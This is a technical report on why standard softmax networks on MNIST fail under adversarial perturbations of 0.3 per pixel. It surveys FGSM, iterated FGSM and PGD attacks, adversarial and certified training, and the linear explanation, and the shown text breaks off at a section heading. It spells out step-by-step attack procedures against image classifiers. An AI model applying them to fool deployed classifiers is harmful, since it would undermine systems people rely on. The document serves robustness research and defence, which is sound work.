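# Why standard softmax networks fail under perturbations of 0.3 per pixel on MNIST

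## The classifier, the attacks and the drop in accuracy

Neural networks that classify ordinary images well can fail on images that someone has deliberately altered, called adversarial examples. A network's robustness is how well its accuracy holds up against alterations of a given size. Much of the research on this subject uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. After ordinary training with a softmax output and a cross-entropy loss (both explained below), a network classifies about 99% of new MNIST digits correctly. If an attacker who knows the network can change every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a simple one-step attack reduces its accuracy to a few percent, and an attack that takes several smaller steps reduces it to almost zero.

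### The digits and the network

MNIST holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. The images come from two older American collections, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high school students. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, which a network receives as a list $x$ of 784 numbers. The stored brightness values run from 0 to 255, and experimenters usually divide them by 255 so that every pixel lies between 0 and 1.

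The network turns these 784 numbers into ten scores, one per digit, called logits. It does so in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit or ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a) = \max(a, 0).$$

The ReLU leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. In a fully connected layer, every unit takes all the outputs of the previous layer as input. A convolutional layer instead applies the same small set of weights at each position of the image. The last layer has no ReLU, and its outputs are the logits $z_0, \dots, z_9$.

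Softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The probabilities come out in the same order as the logits, so softmax never changes which digit wins. For an image whose true digit is $y$, everything therefore depends on the logit gap,

$$g(x) = z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k,$$

and the network makes an error exactly when the gap is negative (leaving ties aside).

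Training needs a smoother measure of error than right or wrong. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true digit:

$$L = -\log p_y = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{z_k - z_y}\Big).$$

Standard training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the average of $L$ small on the unaltered training images. The objective does not include the loss on nearby images.

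An attacker wants a negative logit gap, but the usual attacks push up the loss instead. The two aims are close without being identical. Since the sum above has nine terms and the largest of them is $e^{-g}$,

$$\log(1 + e^{-g}) \le L \le \log(1 + 9e^{-g}).$$

The network misclassifies any image whose loss is above $\log 10$ (about 2.30) and correctly classifies any image whose loss is below $\log 2$ (about 0.69). Between those values, the prediction can be right or wrong.

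### Measuring a perturbation

Write $\delta$ for the change that the attacker adds to the image. There are three common ways to measure its size:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The maximum norm measures only the largest change to any one pixel. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. If a single pixel changes by 0.3, all three norms equal 0.3. If all 784 pixels change by 0.3, the maximum norm is still 0.3, but the L2 norm is 8.4 and the L1 norm is 235.2. Converting a value exactly from one norm to another therefore requires knowing how the change is spread over the image.

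The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest maximum norm a perturbation may have, here 0.3. Every pixel of the altered image must also stay between 0 and 1. Pixel $i$ may therefore take any value from $\max(0, x_i - 0.3)$ to $\min(1, x_i + 0.3)$, and these ranges define the 0.3 box. A black pixel can only brighten, to at most 0.3, and a white pixel can only darken, to no less than 0.7, while a mid-grey pixel can do either.

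### From the first reports to cheap attacks

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported and named "adversarial examples" in deep networks. For each image they looked for the valid perturbation of smallest L2 norm that would make the network output a chosen wrong label. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used a general-purpose optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label, and searched over the weighting.

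Two of their MNIST networks were small fully connected ones with a softmax output, and both misclassified fewer than 2% of the test images. Perturbations with a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the networks' accuracy on the training images to zero. That corresponds to an L2 norm of roughly 1.6 to 1.8, though individual pixels may have moved by much more than 0.06. The direction of the change evidently mattered much more than its size, because random noise did far less harm. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either network, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused errors on 5% and 4.3% of the images.

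"First report" is accurate only for deep networks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace attacks on linear spam filters back to 2004 and describe the gradient-based attacks on images as a parallel discovery by two groups with different aims, one of them their own. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) followed the gradient of a classifier's score until the classifier labelled a "3" from MNIST as a "7". On MNIST they attacked a linear support vector machine, which has no softmax and no hidden layers, and limited the perturbation to an L1 norm of about 20, enough to turn about twenty black pixels fully white.

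The optimisation of Szegedy and colleagues was too slow to run many times over. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. It relies on the input gradient $\nabla_x L$, a list of 784 derivatives that give the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel brightens. The backward pass that computes derivatives for training yields these as well. The attack goes as follows:

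1. Compute the input gradient at the original image.
2. Raise each pixel by $\epsilon$ where its derivative is positive, and lower it by $\epsilon$ where the derivative is negative.
3. Clip the result: set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

As a formula,

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))\big).$$

The attack uses only the sign of each derivative, so a pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. This does not increase the perturbation's maximum norm, which depends only on the largest change to any pixel. If the loss were an exactly linear function of the pixels, no other perturbation within the limit of 0.3 per pixel would raise it more. Clipping removes part of the step, since a black pixel with a negative derivative stays black.

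The loss of a real network is not linear, and the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide 0.3 away. Iterated FGSM (I-FGSM) deals with this by splitting the budget into $M$ steps:

1. Start at the original image, $x^0 = x$.
2. Recompute the gradient at the current image and take an FGSM step of size $\epsilon/M$, with clipping.
3. Repeat until $M$ steps are done.

The $M$ steps of $\epsilon/M$ move each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ in total, so the image cannot leave the box. A pixel can reverse direction between steps if its derivative changes sign.

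Projected gradient descent (PGD) separates the step size from the budget and usually begins somewhere other than the original image:

1. Start at a random point of the box.
2. Take a step of size $\alpha$ along the sign of the gradient at the current image.
3. Project back into the box, which for this norm just means returning each pixel that has strayed to the nearest end of its allowed range.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps. If the network still answers correctly, the attacker may restart from another random point.

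Projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the classifier's loss by descending on the negative of that loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD a standard test. Its MNIST attack used 40 steps of 0.01, so a pixel can move 0.4 in total. That is enough to cross the allowed range of a black or white pixel, which is 0.3 wide, but not that of a mid-grey pixel, which is 0.6 wide.

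The same paper used PGD for adversarial training, which means training on images that an attack has just perturbed against the current network, so that the weights minimise an approximation of the worst loss in the box:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

Mądry and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples with perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel. It classified 98.8% of unaltered test images correctly and 89.3% under their strongest attack, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

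### The collapse at 0.3

With standard training, the network in that paper dropped from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under FGSM. It has two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units.

Other groups have found similar results with other networks. Agrawal, de Alfaro and Helmbold (2019), in *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used fully connected ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 512 units, softmax and cross-entropy as the baseline for their own design. They trained ten of these networks from different random starts and attacked them with a ten-step I-FGSM. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, included an ordinary convolutional network in a comparison across many attacks. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained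 a compact convolutional network for only two passes through the data and attacked it with FGSM and a 20-step PGD. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders* (2023) reports another PGD result.

| Source | Unaltered images | FGSM at 0.3 | Iterated attack at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 99.2% | 6.4% | – |
| Schott and colleagues | 99.1% | 4% | 0% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 98.62% | 1.98% | 0.06% (I-FGSM) |
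| Hummel and colleagues | 98.63% | 1.72% | 0.41% (PGD) |
| *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders* | 99.22% | – | 1.18% (PGD) |

These networks do worse than random guessing, which would score about 10%. The result does not seem to depend on convolution or long training, and across the ten runs of Agrawal and colleagues, accuracy under FGSM had a standard deviation of only 0.42 points. The network with the 1,024-unit layer held up best against FGSM, but its accuracy was still only 6.4%. Its size may have helped, because Mądry and colleagues found that enlarging a network with standard training raised its accuracy under one-step attacks.

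Schott and colleagues also attacked their network with perturbations computed on a substitute network and scaled until the target made an error. Accuracy at 0.3 was again 0%, so an attacker does not need the target's own gradient.

### Accuracy under attack is an upper bound

The quantity of real interest is robust accuracy, the share of test images for which the network answers correctly at every point of the box:

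$$A(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x_n)} g(x') > 0\Big].$$

Here $B_\epsilon(x_n)$ is the box around test image $n$, the logit gap $g$ uses that image's true digit, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An attack tries only a few points in the box. One misclassified point proves that the image is not robust, but an attack can miss such points even when they exist. Accuracy under any attack is therefore at least as high as robust accuracy.

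Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured the difference between the errors an attack finds and those that exist for a few networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so they could express whether a box contains a misclassified point as linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU that might switch on or off inside the box. Given enough time, a solver returns either such a point or a proof that there is none. For one convolutional network that others had trained for robustness, PGD at 0.3 found errors on 22.70% of the test images, while the true figure was 25.79%. The difference was smaller at 0.1 (4.11% against 4.38%, for another network of the same design) and larger at 0.4 (39.22% against 48.98%).

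For standard networks at 0.3, the distinction hardly affects the conclusion. If I-FGSM leaves 0.06% of the images correct, robust accuracy is between zero and 0.06%. The PGD used by Hummel and colleagues was quite weak, since 20 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel at most 0.2 from its starting point, but it still left only 0.41% correct. High figures are less trustworthy. Agrawal and colleagues report 81.20% for their ReLU network under a different form of PGD, but that attack must have failed, because I-FGSM succeeded against networks of the same design. A later section, on softmax saturation, covers why the PGD attack failed.

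### Why the budget has to match

Biggio and Roli recommend reporting accuracy as a curve over attack strength, and the results from Hummel and colleagues show why. At a perturbation limit of 0.10 per pixel, their network classified 84.62% of the images correctly under FGSM and 75.14% under PGD. Those figures fell to 60.20% and 32.47% at 0.15, and to 27.89% and 6.02% at 0.20. Most of the drop happens between 0.10 and 0.20, so accuracy at one point in that range is a poor guide to accuracy at another.

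This matters most for the well-known MNIST figures of Goodfellow and colleagues, which were measured at a budget of 0.25. FGSM at 0.25 gave a 99.9% error rate on a softmax classifier without hidden layers, and 89.4% on a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. The maxout network kept 10.6% accuracy, against 6.4% for the network of Mądry and colleagues at 0.3. On the curve above, FGSM accuracy drops by 26 points between 0.20 and 0.30, so the 0.05 difference in budget could easily account for the whole gap, and the figures don't show that the maxout network is more robust.

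### Three questions

The drop in accuracy raises three separate questions that explanations often treat as one. The first is why misclassified images lie so close to correctly classified ones. For half of the test images, Schott and colleagues found an error within 0.08 per pixel, well below the 0.3 limit. The nearest errors may be even closer, because an attack gives only an upper bound on the distance.

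Errors can lie close to an image even when the gradient there gives no useful direction for finding them. Schott and colleagues name this masking of gradients as the most common reason proposed defences looked better than they were. In a standard network, however, one gradient taken at the original image is nearly always enough to find an error within 0.3 per pixel.

The architecture alone cannot explain why training leaves the errors in place. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 6.4% accuracy under FGSM after standard training and 95.6% after adversarial training. Weights that resist the attack therefore exist, but minimising cross-entropy on unaltered digits does not produce them.

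## How large a change of 0.3 per pixel is on MNIST

If the boxes around a "3" and an "8" shared an image, no classifier could label every point of both boxes correctly, and some of the collapse in accuracy would be due to the data rather than to training. Whether boxes overlap depends on how far apart the digits are, which looks very different in the L2 norm than in the maximum norm.

### Distances between digits

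Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives the L2 norm of 8.4 mentioned earlier, but real perturbations have smaller norms because most of an MNIST image is black and clipping cancels any darkening there. If clipping cancels the change at half of the pixels, the norm drops to $0.3\sqrt{392}$, or about 5.9. PGD also changes many pixels by less than the budget allows. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) reports average L2 norms for PGD of 8.9 at a budget of 0.6 and 13.3 at 0.8, which are 53% and 59% of the maximum. The same proportions at 0.3 would give norms of roughly 4.5 to 5.

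The brightness of MNIST's training pixels has a standard deviation of about 0.308. The root-mean-square distance between two random images is therefore at most $0.308\sqrt{2 \times 784} \approx 12.2$, and somewhat less in practice because some pixels are black in nearly every image. A perturbation of length 5.9 is at least about half the typical distance between two digits. Mądry and colleagues show examples with an L2 norm of only 4 and judge that these would mislead people too.

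So 0.3 per pixel is a large change in the L2 norm. The size of the change alone doesn't explain the errors, though, since the stronger random noise that Szegedy and colleagues tried had just as large an L2 norm before any clipping and did little harm.

The maximum norm measures the distance between two images by the pixel that differs most, so a single pixel with ink in one image and none in the other can put them almost 1 apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports an exhaustive search of MNIST for the closest images with different labels. The closest such pair in the training set is 0.737 apart, and no test image is closer than 0.812 to a training image of another digit. On average, the nearest training image of another digit is 0.990 away.

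Any distance above 0.6 keeps two boxes apart. Suppose that an image $p$ lay in the boxes of both $x$ and $x'$. Then at every pixel $i$,

$$|x_i - x'_i| \le |x_i - p_i| + |p_i - x'_i| \le 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6,$$

so two images that differ by more than 0.6 at even one pixel can have no such $p$ in common. The boxes of the closest training pair have a gap of 0.137 between them. They would first touch at a budget of about 0.37, half of 0.737, where the image midway between the two would belong to both.

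With a budget of 0.5 per pixel, an attacker can turn any digit into the same uniform grey square, because no pixel is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. The classifier has to give that square a single label, which is wrong for about nine digits in ten. Mądry and colleagues use this argument to dispute the 70% accuracy that Shaham, Yamada and Negahban measured at a budget of 0.7 using only FGSM. The true accuracy at that budget could not have been much above 10%.

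A change of less than 0.5 per pixel cannot erase the difference between ink and background, because a black pixel stays darker than a white one. Goodfellow and colleagues defended their budget of 0.25 on similar grounds. They thought it fair to expect a classifier to cope with changes within a range of width 0.5, since MNIST pixels record little more than "ink" or "no ink", and they noted that people read such images without difficulty. A budget of 0.3 widens the range to 0.6. Rounding would still restore every pixel that was fully black or fully white, but the claim that people can read the images easily needs separate evidence at 0.3.

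### Robust classifiers exist

Yang and colleagues prove that separated classes always allow a robust classifier. Write $d_k(x)$ for the maximum-norm distance from $x$ to the nearest image of digit $k$ in a given collection, and let the classifier choose the digit with the smallest distance. Take the MNIST training set as the collection, an image $x$ of digit $y$ from it, and any point $x'$ in the box of $x$. For every other digit $k$,

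$$d_y(x') \le \|x' - x\|_\infty \le 0.3, \qquad d_k(x') \ge d_k(x) - \|x' - x\|_\infty \ge 0.737 - 0.3 = 0.437.$$

The correct digit is always nearer, so this classifier makes no error anywhere in the 60,000 training boxes.

The proof is less helpful for new digits, because a test image is not in the collection and may be far from every training image, including those of its own digit. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the labels at random, the nearest image "of another label" usually showed the same digit, yet its average distance from a test image was still 0.904. The argument above covers a test image whose nearest wrong digit is 0.99 away only if there is a training image of its own digit within 0.39. Most test images probably have no training image that close. Schott and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, similar to the one in the proof, which classified 96.9% of unaltered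 test images correctly but only 22% at 0.3. The separation means that overlapping boxes can't explain the failure of standard networks, but it doesn't show that anyone can learn a robust classifier from 60,000 examples.

Trained networks do show this. The 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 is only an upper bound, but more recent work proves its figures, using networks trained so that proofs are easier to find. The usual technique is interval bound propagation. It replaces each pixel with its allowed range and computes what ranges can result in each layer:

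1. Describe the inputs to a layer by the centres $c$ of their ranges and the half-widths $r$.
2. For weights $W$ and constants $b$, the layer's sums have centres $Wc + b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $|W|$ replaces every weight with its absolute value.
3. Apply the ReLU to both ends of each range and pass the results to the next layer.
4. At the output, subtract the highest possible value of each wrong logit from the lowest possible value of the correct one. If all the differences are positive, the whole box is safe.

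The ranges are wider than necessary because the method assumes every unit can take its worst value at once, even where no single image could cause that. Training on the cross-entropy of these worst-case differences minimises an upper bound on the worst loss in the box, whereas PGD training minimises a lower bound. After training, a slower and more exact verifier checks each test image.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) combined the two kinds of training in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They first trained a "teacher" network on PGD examples. They then trained a "student" with the same seven-layer convolutional design to match the teacher's probabilities on perturbed images, using a second loss term to keep the interval bounds tight. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched systematically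 for better training settings for existing methods, including plain interval bound propagation. AutoAttack, in the table below, is a standard set of attacks.

| Network | Unaltered images | Under attack at 0.3 | Certified at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, PGD training | 98.8% | 89.3% (PGD) | – |
| Melis and colleagues, teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% (AutoAttack) | about 0% |
| Melis and colleagues, student | 98.85% | 94.64% (AutoAttack) | 93.98% |
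| Kaulen and colleagues, interval bounds | 98.52% | – | 94.00% |

The teacher's verified accuracy is zero because the proof is difficult, not because the teacher is weak under attack. The verifier could not settle any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The student's two figures bound its robust accuracy between 93.98% and 94.64%. A standard network scores almost zero on the same images under perturbations of the same size, so its failure comes from how it is trained, not from the data.

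It is less clear what prevents methods from getting the last 6%. Kaulen and colleagues found that several methods based on interval bounds converge on nearly the same results at 0.3, and they suspect that the approach has reached its performance limit on this benchmark. Such a limit would come from the method, and nothing in the measured distances between digits explains a limit at 94%.

### What the adversarially trained network learned

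Mądry and colleagues inspected the weights of their robust network and found that its first layer had become very simple. Only 3 of the 32 filters were in use, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. A filter like this no longer compares neighbouring pixels. It computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$$

separately at each pixel, with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For positive $\alpha$, the output is zero until the pixel's brightness passes the threshold $\beta/\alpha$, and a pixel that starts more than 0.3 below the threshold cannot affect the output at all.

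The protection depends on the pixel's original brightness. Take a threshold of 0.5 with $\alpha = 1$ and compare it with binarisation, which rounds every pixel to 0 or 1:

| Pixel | Original value | Range under attack | Output of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ | After binarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0.05 | 0 to 0.35 | always 0 | always 0 |
| Bright | 0.95 | 0.65 to 1 | 0.15 to 0.50 | always 1 |
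| Mid-grey | 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0 to 0.30 | 0 or 1 |

The threshold removes the attack on the dark pixel. The bright pixel stays on, but the attacker can still reduce its output from 0.45 to 0.15. Later layers could also remove this effect by subtracting one thresholded copy from another, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.35) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.65)$ stays at 0.3 for every brightness above 0.65. Neither method protects the mid-grey pixel, but such pixels are rare in MNIST and lie mostly along the edges of strokes.

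The second layer's weights were also sparser and covered a wider range than in the standard network. In the output layer, the constants added to the ten logits became very uneven, and a second robust network with a different random start developed a similar pattern. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are easier to attack and that the network is more cautious about predicting them. These changes all came from PGD training alone. Training on FGSM examples at this budget gave no resistance to PGD, for reasons explained in the discussion of local linearity below.

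A network with only 2 and 4 filters in its convolutional layers gave the same answer for every image after PGD training, although standard training could still make a network of that size accurate. Sharma and Chen saw a similar failure when they retrained the full-sized network at other perturbation budgets. At 0.3 it reached 98.16% accuracy on unaltered images and 91.14% under PGD. At 0.4 both figures were 11.35%, the score for calling every test image a "1". Zhang and colleagues have since trained a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at 0.4, so the failure at that budget also came from the training procedure.

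### Is it only binarisation?

If the robust network mostly thresholds its input, rounding the pixels beforehand might give the same benefit. Schott and colleagues tried this with an ordinary convolutional network, binarising the images in both training and testing. They concluded that the network of Mądry and colleagues does not do much better. The median results support this, since for both networks the median image needed a change of 0.34 per pixel before any attack succeeded. But when changes were limited to 0.3, Mądry's network kept 88% accuracy and the binarised one 64%. Mądry's network was trained against changes of up to 0.3 and its accuracy falls steeply just beyond that, so a comparison at 0.3 favours it. Even so, binarisation alone raised accuracy from 0% to 64%, which suggests that a large part of the standard network's weakness comes from small changes to pixels that are almost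 black or almost white. After rounding, an attacker limited to changes of 0.3 can flip only pixels that started between 0.2 and 0.8.

By contrast, when Mądry and colleagues built the features of their robust network into another network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

Two differences could explain why these results disagree. First, a ReLU threshold still lets changes to bright pixels through, as the table shows, and the later layers may amplify them, whereas binarisation blocks those changes. Second, the later layers of Schott and colleagues' binarised network had learned from binarised images, while hand-set weights may not suit the layers around them.

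The attacks may also explain part of the gap. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack on a binarised network needs a substitute for the true gradient. Schott and colleagues used such substitutes, along with numerical estimates and perturbations from other networks. No single attack reduced accuracy below 67%, but taking the best attack for each image reduced it to 64%. A better attack might lower it further. A ReLU threshold has a usable gradient wherever the pixel is above it, so PGD needs no substitute there. The 64% is therefore less reliable than the 0%, and the true difference between the two designs could be smaller than measured.

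### Attacks that ignore the 0.3 limit

A change of 1 gets past a threshold that stops a change of 0.3. Schott and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained network without limiting the change to any single pixel, and most of its advantage over the standard network disappeared. The median L2 norm of the smallest successful perturbation was 1.4, compared with 1.1 for the standard network. When they counted only changed pixels, the adversarially trained network was weaker than the standard one, with a median of 4 changed pixels needed to fool it compared with 9.

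Mądry and colleagues had reported good accuracy even at an L2 norm of 4.5, measured with PGD, but the thresholds seem to have made that attack less effective. A dark pixel below every threshold has a gradient of zero even if a much larger change there would matter, so the gradient can't guide an attack to that change. The Boundary Attack, which uses the network's answers instead of gradients, found the perturbations of norm 1.4. An iterated gradient attack in the L2 norm needed 4.8 against the same network.

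Sharma and Chen attacked the robust network without access to its weights. They computed perturbations on three standard networks, using an attack that keeps the L1 and L2 norms small, and then tried them on the robust one. Perturbations with an average L2 norm of 2.6 fooled it on 39.9% of images, and those with an average of 4.2 fooled it on 94.5%. The largest change to a single pixel averaged 0.80 in the weaker setting and 0.97 in the stronger one. Sharma and Chen describe the visible distortion as minimal. This is more plausible for the weaker setting, since Mądry and colleagues thought a norm of 4 could confuse people.

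These attacks are consistent with the certified results, which cover only changes of at most 0.3 per pixel. They show that adversarial training made the network robust to one type of perturbation, and that robustness at 0.3 is a narrower ability than reading digits the way people do.

### When the digit itself changes

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) disputes the assumption, made so far in this report, that the right answer stays the same throughout the box. If a perturbation within the budget turns a "3" into something people read as a "5", a network that still classifies it as a "3" counts as robust but is wrong.

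They looked for such cases with an automatic procedure, which they ran on 100 test images. It found the closest training image of another digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the test image towards it as far as the perturbation limit allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

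| Budget | Automated changes | Changes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

None of the unaltered images received a new label. The jump at 0.4 makes the 87% certified accuracy at that budget look much less impressive. Zhang and colleagues' network agreed with people on only 12% of the images altered by hand, because it kept giving the original label, as its certificate guarantees.

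These results are compatible with the distances Yang and colleagues measured, which show that no other MNIST digit lies in the box. The box can still contain images outside the dataset that people would read differently, such as a digit with faint new strokes at a brightness of 0.3 and its old strokes dimmed to 0.7. A network with a threshold at 0.5 would discard the new strokes, but a person may well count them as ink.

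The objection makes high robust accuracy at 0.3 less valuable, but not worthless. If the 26% held for the whole test set, a network certified on 94% of the images would have to disagree with people somewhere inside the boxes around at least 20% of them. The true share could be higher, since both searches may have missed changes that would have worked. An ideal classifier would therefore score below 100% on the usual measure at this budget.

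The objection does little to excuse the standard network, which fails on nearly every image, including the large majority for which a deliberate search found no way to change the digit people see. It also often disagrees with people when the digit does change. On the images that people relabelled at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new label only 33% of the time, and the network of Mądry and colleagues never agreed with it.

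## The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too much like linear functions. An attacker can greatly change the output of a linear function of many pixels by changing each pixel a little. Szegedy and colleagues had suspected nearly the opposite, that adversarial examples came from the strong nonlinearity of deep networks. They compared these examples to the rational numbers among the reals, so rare that a random test would never hit one, yet close to every point.

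Their argument has five steps:

1. Images have limited precision. A file with 8 bits per pixel discards differences below 1/255, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes that small.
2. A linear classifier adds up weighted pixels. With $n$ weights of average size $m$, changing every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the right direction moves the sum by $\epsilon m n$.
3. The limit $\epsilon$ stays the same however many pixels there are, while the movement grows with $n$. With enough pixels, changes that are negligible one by one add up to a large one.
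4. Designers choose ReLU and maxout units because nearly linear units are easier to train. They tune older sigmoid units to stay in their near-linear range for the same reason.
5. A perturbation computed as if the network were linear should therefore fool it.

The precision argument does not apply to MNIST at 0.3, because a change of that size is about 76 of the 255 brightness steps and plainly visible. The reason to expect the same answer there is the contrast between ink and background. The claim about weighted sums follows from arithmetic, but experiments are needed to show whether trained networks are close enough to linear for it to apply.

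### The worst change to a weighted sum

Take a classifier that only has to tell 3s from 7s. Logistic regression computes a score and turns it into a probability that the image is a 3:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(x)}}.$$

The score is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the classifier answers "3" when it is positive. To make it misread a 3, the attacker has to push the score below zero. For any change $\delta$ within the budget,

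$$w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i \;\ge\; -\sum_i |w_i||\delta_i| \;\ge\; -\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = -\epsilon \|w\|_1.$$

The change $\delta = -\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ reaches this limit, so no other change within the budget does more damage. For a 7, the attacker adds $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ instead. The gradient of the loss is a multiple of $w$, so FGSM finds the worst change in one step.

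Suppose all 784 weights have size 0.05, with mixed signs, and the classifier assigns log-odds of 5 to an image of a 3. Changing one pixel by 0.3 shifts the log-odds by only 0.015, but changing all of them can shift the log-odds by $784 \times 0.015 = 11.76$. If the attacker picks the signs of the changes at random, most of the effects cancel, and the shift has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $0.015\sqrt{784} = 0.42$.

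| Change to the image | Shift in log-odds | New log-odds | Probability of the correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 0.993 |
| Random signs | typically within 0.42 | 4.58 to 5.42 | 0.990 to 0.996 |
| Worst signs | −11.76 | −6.76 | 0.001 |
| Worst signs, half of the pixels blocked | −5.88 | −0.88 | 0.29 |

The last row allows for clipping. Lowering the score means darkening pixels with positive weights and brightening pixels with negative ones, so the largest possible drop is

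$$\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i \min(\epsilon, x_i) \;+\; \sum_{w_i < 0} |w_i| \min(\epsilon, 1 - x_i).$$

If every pixel is fully black or white and clipping blocks the change to half of them, the drop is half as large, which is still enough here. In practice, clipping probably protects the classifier less than that, because in a correctly classified image, ink tends to lie where the weights are positive and background where they are negative. In both places, the attacker can change the pixel in the direction that lowers the score.

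Without clipping, the image is safe exactly when $s(x) > \epsilon\|w\|_1$, so the ratio $s(x)/\|w\|_1$ is the distance to the decision boundary in the maximum norm. In the example, this distance is $5/39.2$, or about 0.13 per pixel. A high predicted probability doesn't guarantee a large distance, because multiplying all the weights and the constant by ten makes the classifier far more confident but leaves the distance unchanged.

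### Ten digits and hidden layers

Softmax regression extends the model to ten digits without adding a hidden layer. Each digit $k$ has its own weight vector $w_k$ and logit $z_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$. The lead of the true digit $y$ over a rival $k$ is again a weighted sum of the pixels:

$$z_y - z_k = (w_y - w_k)\cdot x + b_y - b_k.$$

The perturbation that most reduces the lead of the correct class $y$ over a rival $k$ is $-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_y - w_k)$, which cuts it by $\epsilon\|w_y - w_k\|_1$. If we ignore clipping, some perturbation within the budget causes an error whenever this reduction exceeds the lead over at least one of the nine rivals.

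FGSM does not try the rivals one at a time. It follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss,

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k (w_k - w_y),$$

which gives more weight to rivals that the model already considers likely. When one rival holds nearly all the remaining probability, FGSM attacks that rival almost exactly. When several compete, the step is a compromise and may not be the worst one available.

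Dou, Osher and Wang (2018), in *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks*, prove that FGSM cannot lower the loss of softmax regression at any budget. The loss is convex, so it never lies below its tangent, and FGSM moves uphill along that tangent. Clipping shortens some pixels' moves but reverses none, so the result still holds.

The argument is no longer a proof once the network has hidden layers. A ReLU network is exactly linear wherever no unit switches on or off, and a maxout network is linear wherever the same sum stays the largest in each unit. The formulas above hold inside one such region, with local weights in place of $w_k$, but a perturbation of 0.3 per pixel can cross many regions, each with different weights.

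Dou and colleagues extend their theorem to ReLU networks, but only for budgets too small to switch any unit. For one hidden layer with weight matrix $W$, they require

$$\epsilon < \frac{\min_j |(Wx)_j|}{\max_j \sum_i |W_{ji}|},$$

the smallest sum entering any unit divided by the largest L1 norm of any unit's weights. If the smallest sum were 0.1 and the largest norm 39.2, as in the example, the theorem would cover budgets up to about 0.0026. That is more than a hundred times smaller than 0.3. Lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, accordingly present the extension to deep networks as a hypothesis.

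### Tests at a budget of 0.25

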